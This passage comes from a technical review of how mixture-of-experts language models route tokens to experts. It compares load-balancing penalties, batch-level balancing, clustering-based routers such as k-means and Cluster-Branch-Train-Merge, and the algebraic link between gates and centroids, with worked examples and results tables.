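| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

On average, the rows were nearly three times as similar with the penalties. Ahrac and colleagues attribute this to the auxiliary loss. The hidden states in a layer do not average to zero, so if every token moves every row, all the rows can pick up the same average direction.

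The formulas suggest that the z-loss may be the larger cause. The auxiliary loss pushes some rows towards a token and others away, and these changes always add up to zero, as the four in the toy token's table do. The z-loss pushes all the rows the same way, each in proportion to its expert's probability. With 64 experts and scores near zero, as at the start of training, it pushes them all away from the token, which would give them a common component. AdamW rescales the changes, so those from the auxiliary loss may not cancel exactly in practice. The two models differed in both penalties, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

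It is also unclear how much the similarity matters for routing. Adding the vector (10, 10) to every row of the toy router would raise the similarity between the first two rows from 0 to 0.995, but it would not change the choice of experts or their softmax weights, because every score would rise by 30. Ahrac and colleagues argue that similar rows leave the softmax with less information for telling experts apart. That would follow if the differences between rows had also shrunk, but average similarity does not measure those differences. Perplexity on the training text was 15.09 with the penalties and 15.01 with bias balancing, so any harm to prediction was small at this scale.

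### Ignoring what all tokens have in common

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick approach the same question with a proof. They write each hidden state as *μ* + *ξ*, where *μ* is shared by all tokens and *ξ* varies between tokens and averages to zero. They replace the usual auxiliary loss with a simpler one, the squared distance between the average routing probabilities and an even split. They assume that the router scores are small, so that the softmax is approximately linear, and that the router is trained only for balance.

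Under these assumptions the differing parts cancel out in the average, and expert *i*'s mean probability is approximately

$$P_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\left(r_i\cdot\mu - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j r_j\cdot\mu\right)$$

An expert is overused if its row gives the shared vector *μ* a higher score than the other rows do. The load-balancing loss is close to zero only when *r<sub>i</sub>* · *μ* is about the same for every expert. The shared vector then adds about the same amount to every score, so it has little influence on which experts run.

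This fits what Ahrac and colleagues found. Rows that all have the same product with *μ* can be similar and still differ in every direction that affects the choice of expert. Real routers also learn from the prediction error, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect only a partial effect.

The evidence from trained models is suggestive. In gpt-oss-20b, which has an auxiliary loss, hidden states grow more similar in deeper layers, but this similarity does not carry over to the router's outputs after layer 11, and the router gives the shared direction less weight. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which also has an auxiliary loss, shows a related pattern. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which use bias balancing, do not. However, these two models were also trained with a different optimizer, Muon instead of AdamW. In Trinity Mini, hidden states do not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

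### Balancing over small or large batches

The features that tokens share depend on the batch. If a batch contains only program code, the shared vector includes the features that mark tokens as code, and balancing teaches the router to ignore them. If the batch also contains novels and legal texts, the router can use those features to distinguish code from the other text.

Large models train on many processors at once, each holding a micro-batch of a few sequences that often come from a single domain. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that most open training software computed the auxiliary loss within each micro-batch and averaged the results, which pushed the router to spread even a few pages of code evenly over all the experts. Qiu and colleagues instead added up how often each expert was chosen across all processors and computed the loss for the global batch.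 This requires each processor to share only one number per expert.

They compared the two approaches in a model with 3.4 billion total and 0.6 billion active parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens.

| Method | Text counted for balance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | micro-batch of 4 sequences | 8.167 |
| Auxiliary loss | 512 sequences | 8.038 |
| Auxiliary loss | as many tokens as a micro-batch, drawn at random from all 512 sequences | 8.041 |
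| Bias balancing | micro-batch of 4 sequences | 8.521 |
| Bias balancing | 512 sequences | 8.080 |

The random sample of tokens was only as large as a micro-batch but did almost as well as the whole global batch. The gain therefore came from the variety of the text rather than from a more precise count. Weakening the auxiliary loss on micro-batches recovered little of the difference, with a best perplexity of 8.154. Bias balancing was even more sensitive to small batches than the auxiliary loss. Balancing over wider batches also improved larger models. In a model with 15 billion total parameters, it lowered perplexity from 5.778 to 5.603 and raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 48.1 to 54.3.

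Balancing load over the global batch helps most when it is used from the start of training. Over 100,000 steps, this gave a perplexity of 7.199, compared with 7.383 for micro-batch balancing. Switching from micro-batch to global balancing after 10,000 steps lowered perplexity only to 7.283, because routing settles early in training. Global balancing also slowed each step of the largest model by 5.8%, mainly because the load on individual processors became less even.

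The routing patterns also changed. Qiu and colleagues recorded how often each expert ran on text from different domains. With micro-batch balancing, no expert ran on more than 15% of code or mathematics tokens, whereas with global balancing, many ran on more than 20% of mathematics tokens. Chinese law, Chinese literature and other Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, which hardly overlapped with those for code. The overlap between law and literature suggests that the router chooses these experts more for the language than for the subject. The team measured only how often experts ran, and noted that they had not validated specialisation more rigorously. A frequently chosen expert may still compute something that other experts could compute equally well.

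Lewis and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2021. Text on one processor usually comes from one domain, so balancing the load within each processor could prevent experts from specialising. In BASE layers, each processor therefore first sends its tokens to other processors at random.

The results also cast some doubt on the idea that the auxiliary loss itself prevents specialisation. *Seeing but Not Thinking* describes bias balancing as giving experts the most freedom to specialise. But in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the router concentrated its scores on the chosen experts most strongly with a global auxiliary loss, less with bias balancing, and least with a micro-batch auxiliary loss. The models with bias balancing also used a sigmoid instead of a softmax, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The difference between micro-batch and global balancing is better established, because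 they found it in models of three sizes and with both methods.

Even global balancing restricts how experts can divide the text. Yang (2025), in *Latent Prototype Routing*, points out that tokens form groups of very unequal size, so a router that sends each group to its own expert cannot also keep the load even. Yang's router balanced the load almost perfectly in models with 0.6 billion parameters. In a Qwen3-type model, the Gini coefficient of expert load (0 when all experts are equally busy) fell from 0.707 to 0.057, but the test loss rose slightly, from 3.666 to 3.685.

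In Kimi K3, an even load means that each expert runs on 16/896 of all tokens, or about 1.8%. If a subject makes up 1% of the training text, an expert that ran on all of that subject's tokens and no others would have just over half the average load. Its offset would keep rising until it also took tokens from other subjects.

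## Clustering-based routing: sending an input to the nearest centre

Clustering-based routing sends each input to the expert whose centroid, or group centre, is nearest, instead of using a router trained on the prediction error. An input can be a token, a sequence or a whole document. The designer has to supply a vector, often called an embedding, for each input and a measure of distance between vectors.

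### K-means

Most of these routers find their centres with k-means, an algorithm that starts from *K* centres and alternates between two steps. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centres:

$$J = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \sum_{e \in c} \lVert e - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

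Here *e* is a point assigned to cluster *c*, and *μ<sub>c</sub>* is the centre of that cluster. The table follows k-means on the points 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, starting from two badly placed centres.

| Round | Centres | Points assigned to each centre | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | {1} and {2, 3, 8, 9, 10} | 150 |
| 2 | 1 and 6.4 | {1, 2, 3} and {8, 9, 10} | 27.3 |
| 3 | 2 and 9 | {1, 2, 3} and {8, 9, 10} | 4 |

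The user has to choose *K*, often with the elbow method, which looks for the value beyond which adding clusters reduces *J* only slightly. The best *J* for these six points is 77.5 with one cluster, 4 with two and 2.5 with three, so the elbow is at two. *J* does not depend on what an expert would predict for a point.

### A gate made of Gaussian densities

The first mixture of experts to route by centres did take predictions into account. *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts* (Xu, Jordan and Hinton, 1994) introduced it to make the gate easier to train. The usual training method was expectation-maximisation, which estimates how responsible each expert is for each example, refits every part of the model to those estimates, and repeats. Simple experts can be refitted exactly but a softmax gate cannot, so earlier work had adjusted the gate in an inner loop of small steps. The user had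 to choose the step size carefully to keep the loop from diverging.

Xu and colleagues gave each expert *j* a bell-shaped Gaussian density *N<sub>j</sub>* over the input space, with its own centre *m<sub>j</sub>* and spread, and an overall share *α<sub>j</sub>*. The expert's weight for an input is

$$g_j(x) = \frac{\alpha_j N_j(x)}{\sum_i \alpha_i N_i(x)}$$

This is also what a softmax gives if the router scores are the logarithms of *α<sub>j</sub>N<sub>j</sub>*(*x*). During training, the responsibility *h<sub>j</sub>* multiplies each term by the probability that expert *j* gave to the correct output *y*, and the new centre is an average of the inputs, weighted by responsibility:

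$$h_j = \frac{\alpha_j N_j(x)\,P_j(y \mid x)}{\sum_i \alpha_i N_i(x)\,P_i(y \mid x)}, \qquad m_j \leftarrow \frac{\sum_t h_j^{(t)} x^{(t)}}{\sum_t h_j^{(t)}}$$

The index *t* runs over the training examples. Similar averages give the new shares and spreads, so the gate can be updated without an inner loop or step size. The centre update is the same as in k-means, except that one input can count partly towards several centres.

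Suppose two experts have equal shares, centres at 0 and 4, and a variance of 1. For an input at 1, the gate gives the nearer expert a weight of 0.982. If the farther expert gave the correct output 200 times as much probability as the nearer one did, its responsibility would be 79%, and its centre would move towards 1. Each centre therefore moves towards the inputs that its expert predicts well, whereas k-means places centres without using the experts' predictions.

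A drawback of the method is that it maximises the probability of the inputs and outputs together, so part of the fit goes into describing where the inputs lie rather than predicting the outputs. In a test with 1,000 points scattered around two straight lines, the new gate and the softmax gate reached almost the same fit, but the new gate needed about 1.4 million arithmetic operations and the softmax gate 5.3 million.

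Statisticians still work with this gate, for example in *Model Selection for Gaussian-gated Gaussian Mixture of Experts* (2025) and *Regularized Estimation and Feature Selection in Mixtures of Gaussian-Gated Experts Models* (2019), which also uses it to avoid the inner loop. Work on language models has mostly used plain clustering.

### One language model per cluster

The clearest example is Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge, from *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023). The models it used are small and old by current standards. An earlier method, Branch-Train-Merge, trained one expert per labelled domain, but most web text has no such labels. The new method finds the groups itself and works in four steps.

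1. *Cluster.* The program represents each document by its word counts, giving rare words more weight. It leaves out very common words, compresses the result to 100 numbers and runs k-means. Each cluster must receive the same number of documents, a condition the program meets with the same kind of algorithm as BASE layers.
2. *Branch.* It makes one copy of an existing language model, the seed, for each cluster. The seeds came from OPT, a family of open models from Meta.
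3. *Train.* Each copy trains only on the documents in its cluster.
4. *Merge.* The program adds the trained copies to a collection, and they predict the next token together.

Each expert here is a complete language model, so the router mixes the experts' final probabilities for the next token instead of outputs inside a layer. It represents the text so far in the same way as the training documents and measures the distance *d<sub>j</sub>* to each centre. The weights are

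$$w_j \propto \text{top-}k\left[\exp\left(-d_j^2 / T\right)\right]$$

where *T* is a temperature that sets how strongly the nearest experts dominate. For squared distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, a temperature of 0.1 gives weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while a temperature of 1 gives 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The router updates the weights at every token, although fixing them for the second half of a document did no harm.

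The experts never exchange information during training, so the team could train 128 of them on a total of 168 billion tokens with only eight processors per expert. The fixed assignment also prevents the feedback loop that makes a gate collapse.

### More text supports more clusters

Gururangan and colleagues trained on web pages from C4 and academic papers from S2ORC. They kept the total amount of text the same whatever the number of clusters, so each of 16 experts received a sixteenth of it. Every version with more than one cluster predicted held-out documents better than a single model trained on all the text, and the gap widened as the total amount of text increased.

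The best number of clusters also grew with the amount of text, reaching 16 at 168 billion tokens on both collections. With more than 16 clusters, each expert had too little text to learn from. At 128 clusters, each expert received only about 1.3 billion tokens, although the combined model still beat the single model. Experts with 6.7 billion parameters showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

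The table gives perplexity on C4 after 84 billion tokens, at a temperature of 0.1.

| Clusters | Nearest expert only | Top 2 | Top 4 | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.82 | – | – | 13.82 |
| 2 | 13.64 | 13.50 | – | 13.50 |
| 8 | 13.64 | 13.27 | 13.22 | 13.24 |
| 32 | 13.55 | 13.16 | 13.05 | 13.01 |

With 32 clusters, the nearest expert alone gave only a third of the full improvement. Mixing the predictions of several experts gave the rest. Mixing takes more computation, but four experts did nearly as well as all 32. It helped only when the nearest experts had most of the weight. At a temperature of 1, the 32 experts together had a perplexity of 15.04, worse than the single model. The team measured perplexity on only 200 documents from each collection, so the smallest differences in the table may not mean much.

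They also compared 16 experts of 1.3 billion parameters each with a dense model of 6.7 billion. With its top four experts running, the clustered model has 5.2 billion active parameters. It matched the dense model's perplexity on C4 with 29% of the training computation, including what was used to train the seeds. But it needs more storage, because its 16 experts have 20.8 billion parameters in total, about three times as many as the dense model.

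The comparison with a token-routed model is less informative. The team copied the feed-forward blocks of an OPT seed into 32 experts in every other layer and added a gate that chose two experts per token. This model beat the 16-cluster version with small amounts of training text, but as the amount grew it fell behind that version and then behind the dense model. At the largest amounts its loss exploded. Its learning rate could be only a tenth of the one used for the clustered experts. Gururangan and colleagues attribute these problems to the conversion from a dense model, which may work poorly when the kind of text changes. Gated models have since reached trillions of parameters, so the failure is weak evidence about gated routing in general.

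### Testing the clusters themselves

A collection of models often predicts better than one model, even if none of them specialises. To check whether the clusters mattered, Gururangan and colleagues assigned documents to experts at random. These experts did worse than the single dense model, and worse still as their number grew. The improvement from clustering therefore depended on giving each expert related documents.

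Removing the requirement that clusters be equal in size made little difference with eight clusters, but with 32 it consistently raised perplexity. Ordinary k-means tends to produce a long tail of small clusters as the number of clusters *K* grows, and their experts get little text.

The team also compared clusters with human labels, using eight collections that included Wikipedia, Reddit comments, books and mathematics problems. After 5.2 billion tokens, perplexity was 8.5 for a single model, 8.4 for experts assigned by collection and 8.3 for experts assigned by cluster. The clusters did at least as well as the labels, but the three results are close.

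Many of the 32 clusters on C4 have a recognisable subject. The most typical words in one are "patients", "treatment" and "body", and in another "food", "add" and "recipe". Others, such as the cluster with "just", "like" and "don", reflect a style more than a subject. On academic papers, the clusters only partly matched the official fields. Most political science papers fell into one cluster, while physics and computer science papers were spread over several.

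Each expert was trained on only one cluster and, as expected, had the lowest perplexity of all 32 experts on that cluster. The experts for the more conversational clusters also did reasonably well on other clusters, while the expert for the cluster characterised by "app", "phone" and "video" did poorly on nearly all the others.

### When to split the model

Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge started from seed models that others had already trained, so it left open how much shared training is best before the experts separate. Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple studied this question in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026). They first trained one model on all the text, then trained a separate copy on each of 16 balanced k-means clusters. Their router compares a document's opening passage with the cluster centres to choose one expert for the whole document.

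In a small experiment, a network had to memorise two lists of random names and phone numbers. When the lists shared none or half of their entries and training time was short, the best results came from training on both lists together for 20% to 40% of that time, then splitting the network into separately trained experts. When the lists were identical, splitting never helped. Shared training teaches every expert what the clusters have in common before they are trained separately, so that each expert does not have to memorise material it will not need.

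For language models, Seto and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of smaller training runs to predict the best time to split a model. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 720 billion tokens, using shared text for the first 340 billion and then splitting it. Across five specialised collections, its perplexity was on average 9.33% better than that of an unsplit model trained on the same number of tokens. The gains were largest on legal texts and scientific papers. On eight question-answering tests, split models scored 1.5% to 2% higher than unsplit ones of the same size.

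Experts trained separately from the beginning did much worse than either. With little shared training, four clusters did better than 16 or 64, but 16 caught up as the shared part of training grew.

Clustering can also prepare a model that later uses a gate. In *MoE-DisCo*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2026) divided the training text into four clusters and trained a small dense model on each. Every model had one expert and its own copy of everything else. They then averaged the copies, put the four experts behind a gate and trained the whole model briefly on all the text. On C4, this last stage took 4,100 steps to reach a loss that ordinary training reached after 21,150.

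The comparison leaves out the separate training steps, which ran on much cheaper processors. Ye and colleagues put the total saving at 48% to 70% of the cost. Their models had perplexities above 57 on all three datasets, so they were far from fully trained, and it is unclear whether the early advantage would last with further training.

### Clusters for sequences, gates for tokens

A document's cluster can indicate its subject, such as mathematics, but cannot distinguish between the tokens within it. A gate chooses experts for each token, but it can use the subject only to the extent that the token's hidden state encodes it. *Mixture-of-Clustered-Experts* (Eo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses both document clusters and a gate.

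A separate model turns each input sequence into an embedding, and k-means assigns the sequence to a cluster. The elbow method suggested four clusters for the embedding model Instructor and seven for E5. Each cluster has its own gate and four experts, and the gate chooses two of those experts for each token. The experts are adapters, small trainable modules attached to an existing dense model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

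Eo and colleagues trained it on about a million instructions with answers, covering general tasks, code and mathematics. Averaged over all their benchmarks, the version with seven clusters scored 37.99, against 35.62 for a similar model with an ordinary gate. The gain was largest on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 33.21 to 41.93, slightly above the 40.11 scored by a model trained only on mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the seven-cluster version scored slightly lower than the model with the ordinary gate.

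They also removed each routing stage in turn from the four-cluster version.

| Routing | MBPP (code) | MathQA (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | ARC-Easy (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, then gates | 23.55 | 30.12 | 21.10 | 72.26 |
| Gates only | 21.72 | 29.01 | 20.68 | 71.13 |
| Clusters only | 20.62 | 29.65 | 20.05 | 71.63 |

Both stages helped on every test, usually by about one point. The clusters-only scores on the first three tests are identical to those of a version with one expert per group. That version has four experts instead of 16, so some of its drop in score may come from having fewer experts rather than from the missing gate.

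The four clusters loosely match subjects. Most coding problems went to one cluster and most science questions to another, while mathematics was split between two and general knowledge was spread across all four. Eo and colleagues acknowledge they can interpret only the distinctive clusters, such as those for code and mathematics.

### Centres that learn inside the layer

Latent Prototype Routing, the method Yang used to balance load almost perfectly, applies clustering to individual tokens inside each expert layer. It compresses the hidden state to 16 numbers and compares them with each expert's prototype, a vector that serves as its centre. Yang compresses the state because distances and dot products separate points less clearly when vectors have very many dimensions.

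Three added penalties shape the clusters. The first spreads out the compressed vectors of different tokens by pushing them towards right angles with each other. The second pulls the prototypes towards the tokens that resemble them, much as k-means moves a centre to the mean of its points. The third keeps the distribution of the compressed vectors close to a standard normal distribution. The router is also trained on the prediction error, so the method is a gate with clustering built into its training.

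The spreading penalty is responsible for most of the load balancing. Removing it in a smaller test raised the Gini coefficient of expert load from 0.06 to 0.716 and the test loss from 4.86 to 5.01. Removing either of the other two raised the Gini coefficient only to 0.115 and slightly improved the loss. This router therefore balances load largely by moving tokens apart, rather than by finding existing groups of equal size.

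The small loss in quality that Yang measured in a Qwen3-type model also appeared in two other designs. In a Mixtral-type model, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.635 to 0.047 while the test loss rose from 3.683 to 3.747. In a DeepSeek-V3-type model, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.790 to 0.036 and the loss rose from 3.673 to 3.720. Yang expects balanced routing to be worthwhile in larger models, where idle experts waste more capacity. These experiments could not test that, because the models had 0.6 billion parameters and trained on at most a billion tokens.

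### What the embedding leaves out

K-means groups texts that the embedding places close together. An embedding based on word counts places a legal judgment and a news story about the same trial near each other, even if an expert would need different skills to continue each one. Gururangan and colleagues note that their embedding relies on domains differing in vocabulary.

In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether similar texts also train a model in similar ways. For 500 pairs of sentences, they compared the similarity of the embeddings with the similarity of the gradients, the directions in which training on each sentence would change the weights of Llama 2. The two were poorly correlated. They then grouped training examples by gradient instead of by embedding and trained one adapter per group. They also trained a small classifier to pick the group for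 new inputs, because computing a gradient for each would be too slow.

The table shows their accuracy with Llama 2 on a mixture of four subjects and on two sets of mathematics problems.

| How the adapters divide the examples | Mixed subjects | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for everything | 48.1 | 47.6 | 28.4 |
| Random groups | 38.3 | 35.4 | 24.3 |
| K-means on embeddings | 53.3 | 53.1 | 32.9 |
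| Groups by gradient | 59.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

K-means captured much of the benefit on two of the tests, but only about a quarter of it on MATH. With a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, k-means scored 19.3 on MATH, below the single adapter's 20.4. The groups found by gradient often crossed subjects. One combined programming words, such as "function" and "return", with finance words, such as "price". These experiments used adapters and a few thousand examples per subject, so they do not show how large the difference would be for experts trained from the start.

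Clusters fixed before training also cannot adjust to what the experts turn out to do well or badly. Gururangan and colleagues tested the 16-cluster model on six text classification tasks, with four experts running. Weighting experts by distance gave an average accuracy of 68.8%. When they instead tried every expert on eight practice examples and weighted each by its accuracy, the average rose to 71.9%. The nearest expert was not always the best one, because distance to a centre does not measure how well an expert performs.

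Updating the centres during training solves part of this problem. Ahrac and colleagues built a k-means router into the layers of a language model and updated its centres at every step, using running averages of the tokens each expert received. The centres therefore follow the hidden states as the model learns. But unlike the updates to the Gaussian gate's centres in 1994, these updates don't directly account for how well each expert predicted.

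## How far gates and clusters really differ

A clustering router picks the nearest centre, and a linear gate picks the highest score. A few lines of algebra turn the first rule into the second, so the important differences lie in how each router gets its vectors.

### Turning distances into router scores

Suppose a clustering router has centres *c<sub>i</sub>* and converts squared distances into weights with a softmax at temperature *T*, as Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge does. The squared distance expands to

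$$\lVert x - c_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,c_i \cdot x + \lVert c_i \rVert^2$$

The term ‖*x*‖² is the same for every expert, and a softmax ignores anything that adds equally to all scores. This leaves a linear score:

$$z_i = \frac{2}{T}\,c_i \cdot x - \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}{T}$$

A softmax over distances is therefore a gate. Each expert's row is its centre times 2/*T*, and its fixed bias depends on the length of its centre. The table gives a numerical check for centres (1, 0) and (0, 2), temperature 1 and input (1, 1).

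| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Squared distance from the input | 1 | 2 |
| Score from the distance | −1 | −2 |
| Equivalent router row | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Equivalent bias | −1 | −4 |
| Score from the gate | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Weight, by either route | 0.731 | 0.269 |

Without the bias, the scores would be 2 and 4, and the gate would rank expert 2 first because its centre is a longer vector, even though it is farther from the input.

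The gates described so far have no such bias, but they can usually be rewritten as distances too. Adding the same vector *v* to every router row adds the same amount to every score, so it does not change the softmax weights. If some *v* gives all the rows the same length, the centres *c<sub>i</sub>* = (*T*/2)(*r<sub>i</sub>* + *v*) also have equal lengths, so their biases are equal and do not affect the softmax weights. Such a *v* exists if a sphere passes through the end points of all the rows. There is always such a sphere if the number of experts is at most the number of dimensions plus one and the rows are in general position, just as a circle passes through any three points in a plane that do not lie on a line.

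The first three rows of the toy layer, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, −0.5), lie on a circle around (0.275, 0.275). Subtracting that point from each row gives the centres for a temperature of 2. The squared distances from the token (2, 1) to these centres are 3.25, 5.25 and 7.05. Multiplying each by −½ gives scores with the same gaps as the router scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The fourth row, (−1, 1), is off the circle, because a circle can generally be drawn through three points in a plane but not four. Adding a fixed offset of 0.775 to that expert's distance score restores the match. With such offsets, any linear softmax gate can be written in terms of distances to centres.

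Large models are far below the limit. Kimi K3, for example, has 896 experts per layer but 7,168 dimensions. (It uses a sigmoid, whose outputs change when all scores shift together, so only the ranking of the raw scores carries over.) With so many spare dimensions, infinitely many sets of centres give the same routing. Such centres exist for any gate, even a random one, so the algebra cannot show that tokens actually gather around them.

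Some routers use cosine similarity, which is closely related to distance. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the nearest centre also has the highest cosine. But cosine similarity ignores the length of the hidden state, which affects the weights in a linear gate. For example, doubling the toy token to (4, 2) doubles the gap between the top two scores and raises the larger weight from 0.731 to 0.881.

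Bias balancing evens out the load with offsets, which move the border between two centres without moving the centres. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with separate offsets for text and image tokens, because the total load could be balanced even if an expert received too many tokens of one kind. Both kinds of token use the same router rows, but the borders between experts differ.

### What places the centres, and when

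If the formulas are nearly the same, gates and clusters differ mainly in what sets the positions of the centres, when the centres stop moving, and what the router sends to an expert.

| Router | What places the centres | When they stop moving | What it routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gate | prediction error | end of training | each token, at each layer |
| Gaussian gate of 1994 | the inputs, weighted by how well each expert predicts | end of training | each example |
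| Online k-means router | running averages of the tokens each expert receives | end of training | each token, at each layer |
| Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge | the spread of the documents' word counts | before the experts train | whole documents in training |

The last column probably matters more to specialisation than the choice between products and distances, because document clustering gives every token in a text the same assignment.

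The online k-means router is the most useful comparison for a learned gate because both route the same tokens at the same layers and keep adjusting throughout training. The main difference is that the k-means router does not use the prediction error to move its centres.

### Why router rows come to resemble centroids

Ahrac and colleagues argue that a learned gate behaves partly like a clustering algorithm, although it wasn't designed to. Their argument depends on how an expert processes a token. In most current models, the expert multiplies the hidden state by two matrices, usually called the gate projection and the up projection. They are called the control matrix and the value matrix here, to avoid confusion with the router's gate. The control matrix's output, after a nonlinear function, controls how much of the value matrix's output passes through. A third matrix returns the result to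 the layer's width.

Training changes each row of a weight matrix by an error signal multiplied by the matrix's input. The router and the expert's two input matrices all have the same input, the hidden state *x*. With plain gradient steps of size *η*, the router row *r<sub>i</sub>* and any row *u* of the expert's input matrices therefore become

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{start}} - \eta \sum_t \gamma_{i,t}\,x_t, \qquad u = u^{\text{start}} - \eta \sum_t \delta_t\,x_t$$

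Both sums run over the tokens *t* that expert *i* processed. The number *γ<sub>i,t</sub>* is the factor *w<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>* − *ā*) from the section on gated routing, and *δ<sub>t</sub>* is the error signal for that row of the expert. The router row and the expert's input weights are both weighted sums of the same hidden states, a link that Ahrac and colleagues call geometric coupling.

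A k-means centre is also a sum over the tokens an expert received, but every token has the same positive weight. A token's weight in a router row can also be negative, as it was for expert 2 in the toy layer's training step. The table compares that step, on the token (2, 1), with one update of a running average.

| Expert | Starting vector | Gate row after one step | Running average after one step |
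|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (helped) | (1, 0) | (1.079, 0.039) | (1.01, 0.01) |
| 2 (hurt) | (0, 1) | (−0.079, 0.961) | (0.02, 1.00) |

The running average here keeps 99% of the old vector and adds 1% of the token, the same proportions as in the k-means router of Ahrac and colleagues. It moves both experts' vectors towards the token, because both experts processed it, whereas the gate moves expert 2's row away from the token.

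The coupling does not guarantee that a router row and its expert's weights end up pointing the same way, because the two sums can weight the same token with opposite signs and AdamW rescales each coordinate. Whether they align in practice is an empirical question.

### Tests on trained models

Ahrac and colleagues looked for the link in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave each model 1,000 Wikipedia article titles and recorded the router score of every chosen expert at the last token. They also measured how strongly each of these experts responded, as the overall size of its control and value results before the nonlinear function. In all three models, experts with higher scores tended to respond more strongly.

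A harder test is whether the experts the router chose respond more strongly to a token than those it did not choose. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, and the number of layers in which it was positive.

| Model | Control matrix | Value matrix |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 (16 of 16 layers) | +0.292 (16 of 16) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 (48 of 48) | −0.014 (13 of 48) |
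| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 (22 of 40) | +0.281 (39 of 40) |

The link is clear in OLMoE, but in the other two models it holds for only one of the two matrices. OLMoE shows the link most strongly even though it was trained with the auxiliary loss and z-loss, which Ahrac and colleagues blame for weakening the coupling.

The link was already present in OLMoE's first available checkpoint, after 5,000 training steps. It was strongest at or before 20,000 steps and then weakened, but it remained positive to the end of training at 1.22 million steps. In a smaller model that the team followed from the start, the correlation was higher for experts the router had chosen than for experts it had not chosen or for router rows paired with the wrong experts.

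They also tested whether experts use the information in the router's direction. Working on one OLMoE layer at a time, they removed from each chosen expert's input the component along its own router row, while keeping the choice of experts and their weights fixed. For comparison, they removed components along 32 other directions taken from the same expert's weights, all perpendicular to the router row. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the typical comparison direction did. The router direction was among the five most damaging of the 33 directions in 14 layers, but the most damaging in only one. In layer 13, removing it slightly improved the predictions.

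This is reasonable evidence that the direction matters to the expert's own computation. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because tokens tend to reach an expert when they have a large component along its row. Removing this component may take away more of the input than removing another.

### A router made of running averages

If a router row is mostly a summary of the tokens its expert has processed, an explicit summary should route nearly as well. Ahrac and colleagues built the online k-means router to test this. At every training step, each expert's centroid moves 1% of the way towards the mean of the hidden states the expert has just received. The router takes the cosine similarity between the token and each centroid, adds an offset adjusted by bias balancing, and picks the experts with the highest totals. No part of the router is trained by gradient descent.

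They compared it with three gates in the 1-billion-parameter model from their load-balancing experiment. One gate combined bias balancing with a mild penalty for uneven expert use within a single sequence, a combination that *DeepSeek-V4* also describes. The last column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the average.

| Router | Trained router weights | Perplexity, training text | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, the Pile | Excess load |
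|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, auxiliary loss and z-loss | 590,000 | 15.09 | 20.54 | 11.82 | 52.6% |
| Gate, bias balancing and sequence penalty | 590,000 | 15.03 | 20.44 | 11.77 | 10.2% |
| Gate, bias balancing | 590,000 | 15.01 | 20.40 | 11.76 | 8.4% |
| Online k-means | 0 | 15.40 | 21.01 | 12.09 | 3.7% |

The k-means router spread the load most evenly. Its perplexity was 2.6% higher than the best gate's on the training text, and about 3% higher on the two held-out collections. Most of what the gate contributes in this model can therefore come from tracking the average of each expert's tokens.

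The remaining gap was uneven across tokens. Ahrac and colleagues compared the k-means router with the bias-balanced gate on 6.9 million held-out tokens. The two did equally well when the next token was very common, but on the rarest tenth of next tokens the k-means model's loss was 0.061 higher, or about 6% in perplexity. The gap was also 2.7 times larger for tokens whose sixth and seventh experts had nearly equal scores than for tokens with a clear choice. K-means represents each group by its average, which describes typical members well but plausibly fails on rare tokens and those between groups. A gate can use the prediction error to place borders where the choice of expert matters.

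Part of the gap could come from the cosine similarity rather than from the averaging. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared a linear gate with routers that learn their centres from the prediction error but score tokens by cosine similarity in a 64-dimensional space. The models had about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer, each a single neuron. The linear gate reached a perplexity of 32.76, and the best cosine router reached 33.93 with fewer than a fifth as many weights. Giving the cosine router as many weights as the gate closed two thirds of the difference, leaving about 1.2%.

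Ahrac and colleagues tested only one model size, and they present the k-means router as a test of their explanation rather than as something to deploy.

### Fixed assignments that never learn

The k-means router still adapts to the hidden states. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) instead fixes the assignment before training. Its hash routing uses a table that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert, often at random. The expert still processes the full hidden state, so context affects its output but not the choice of expert.

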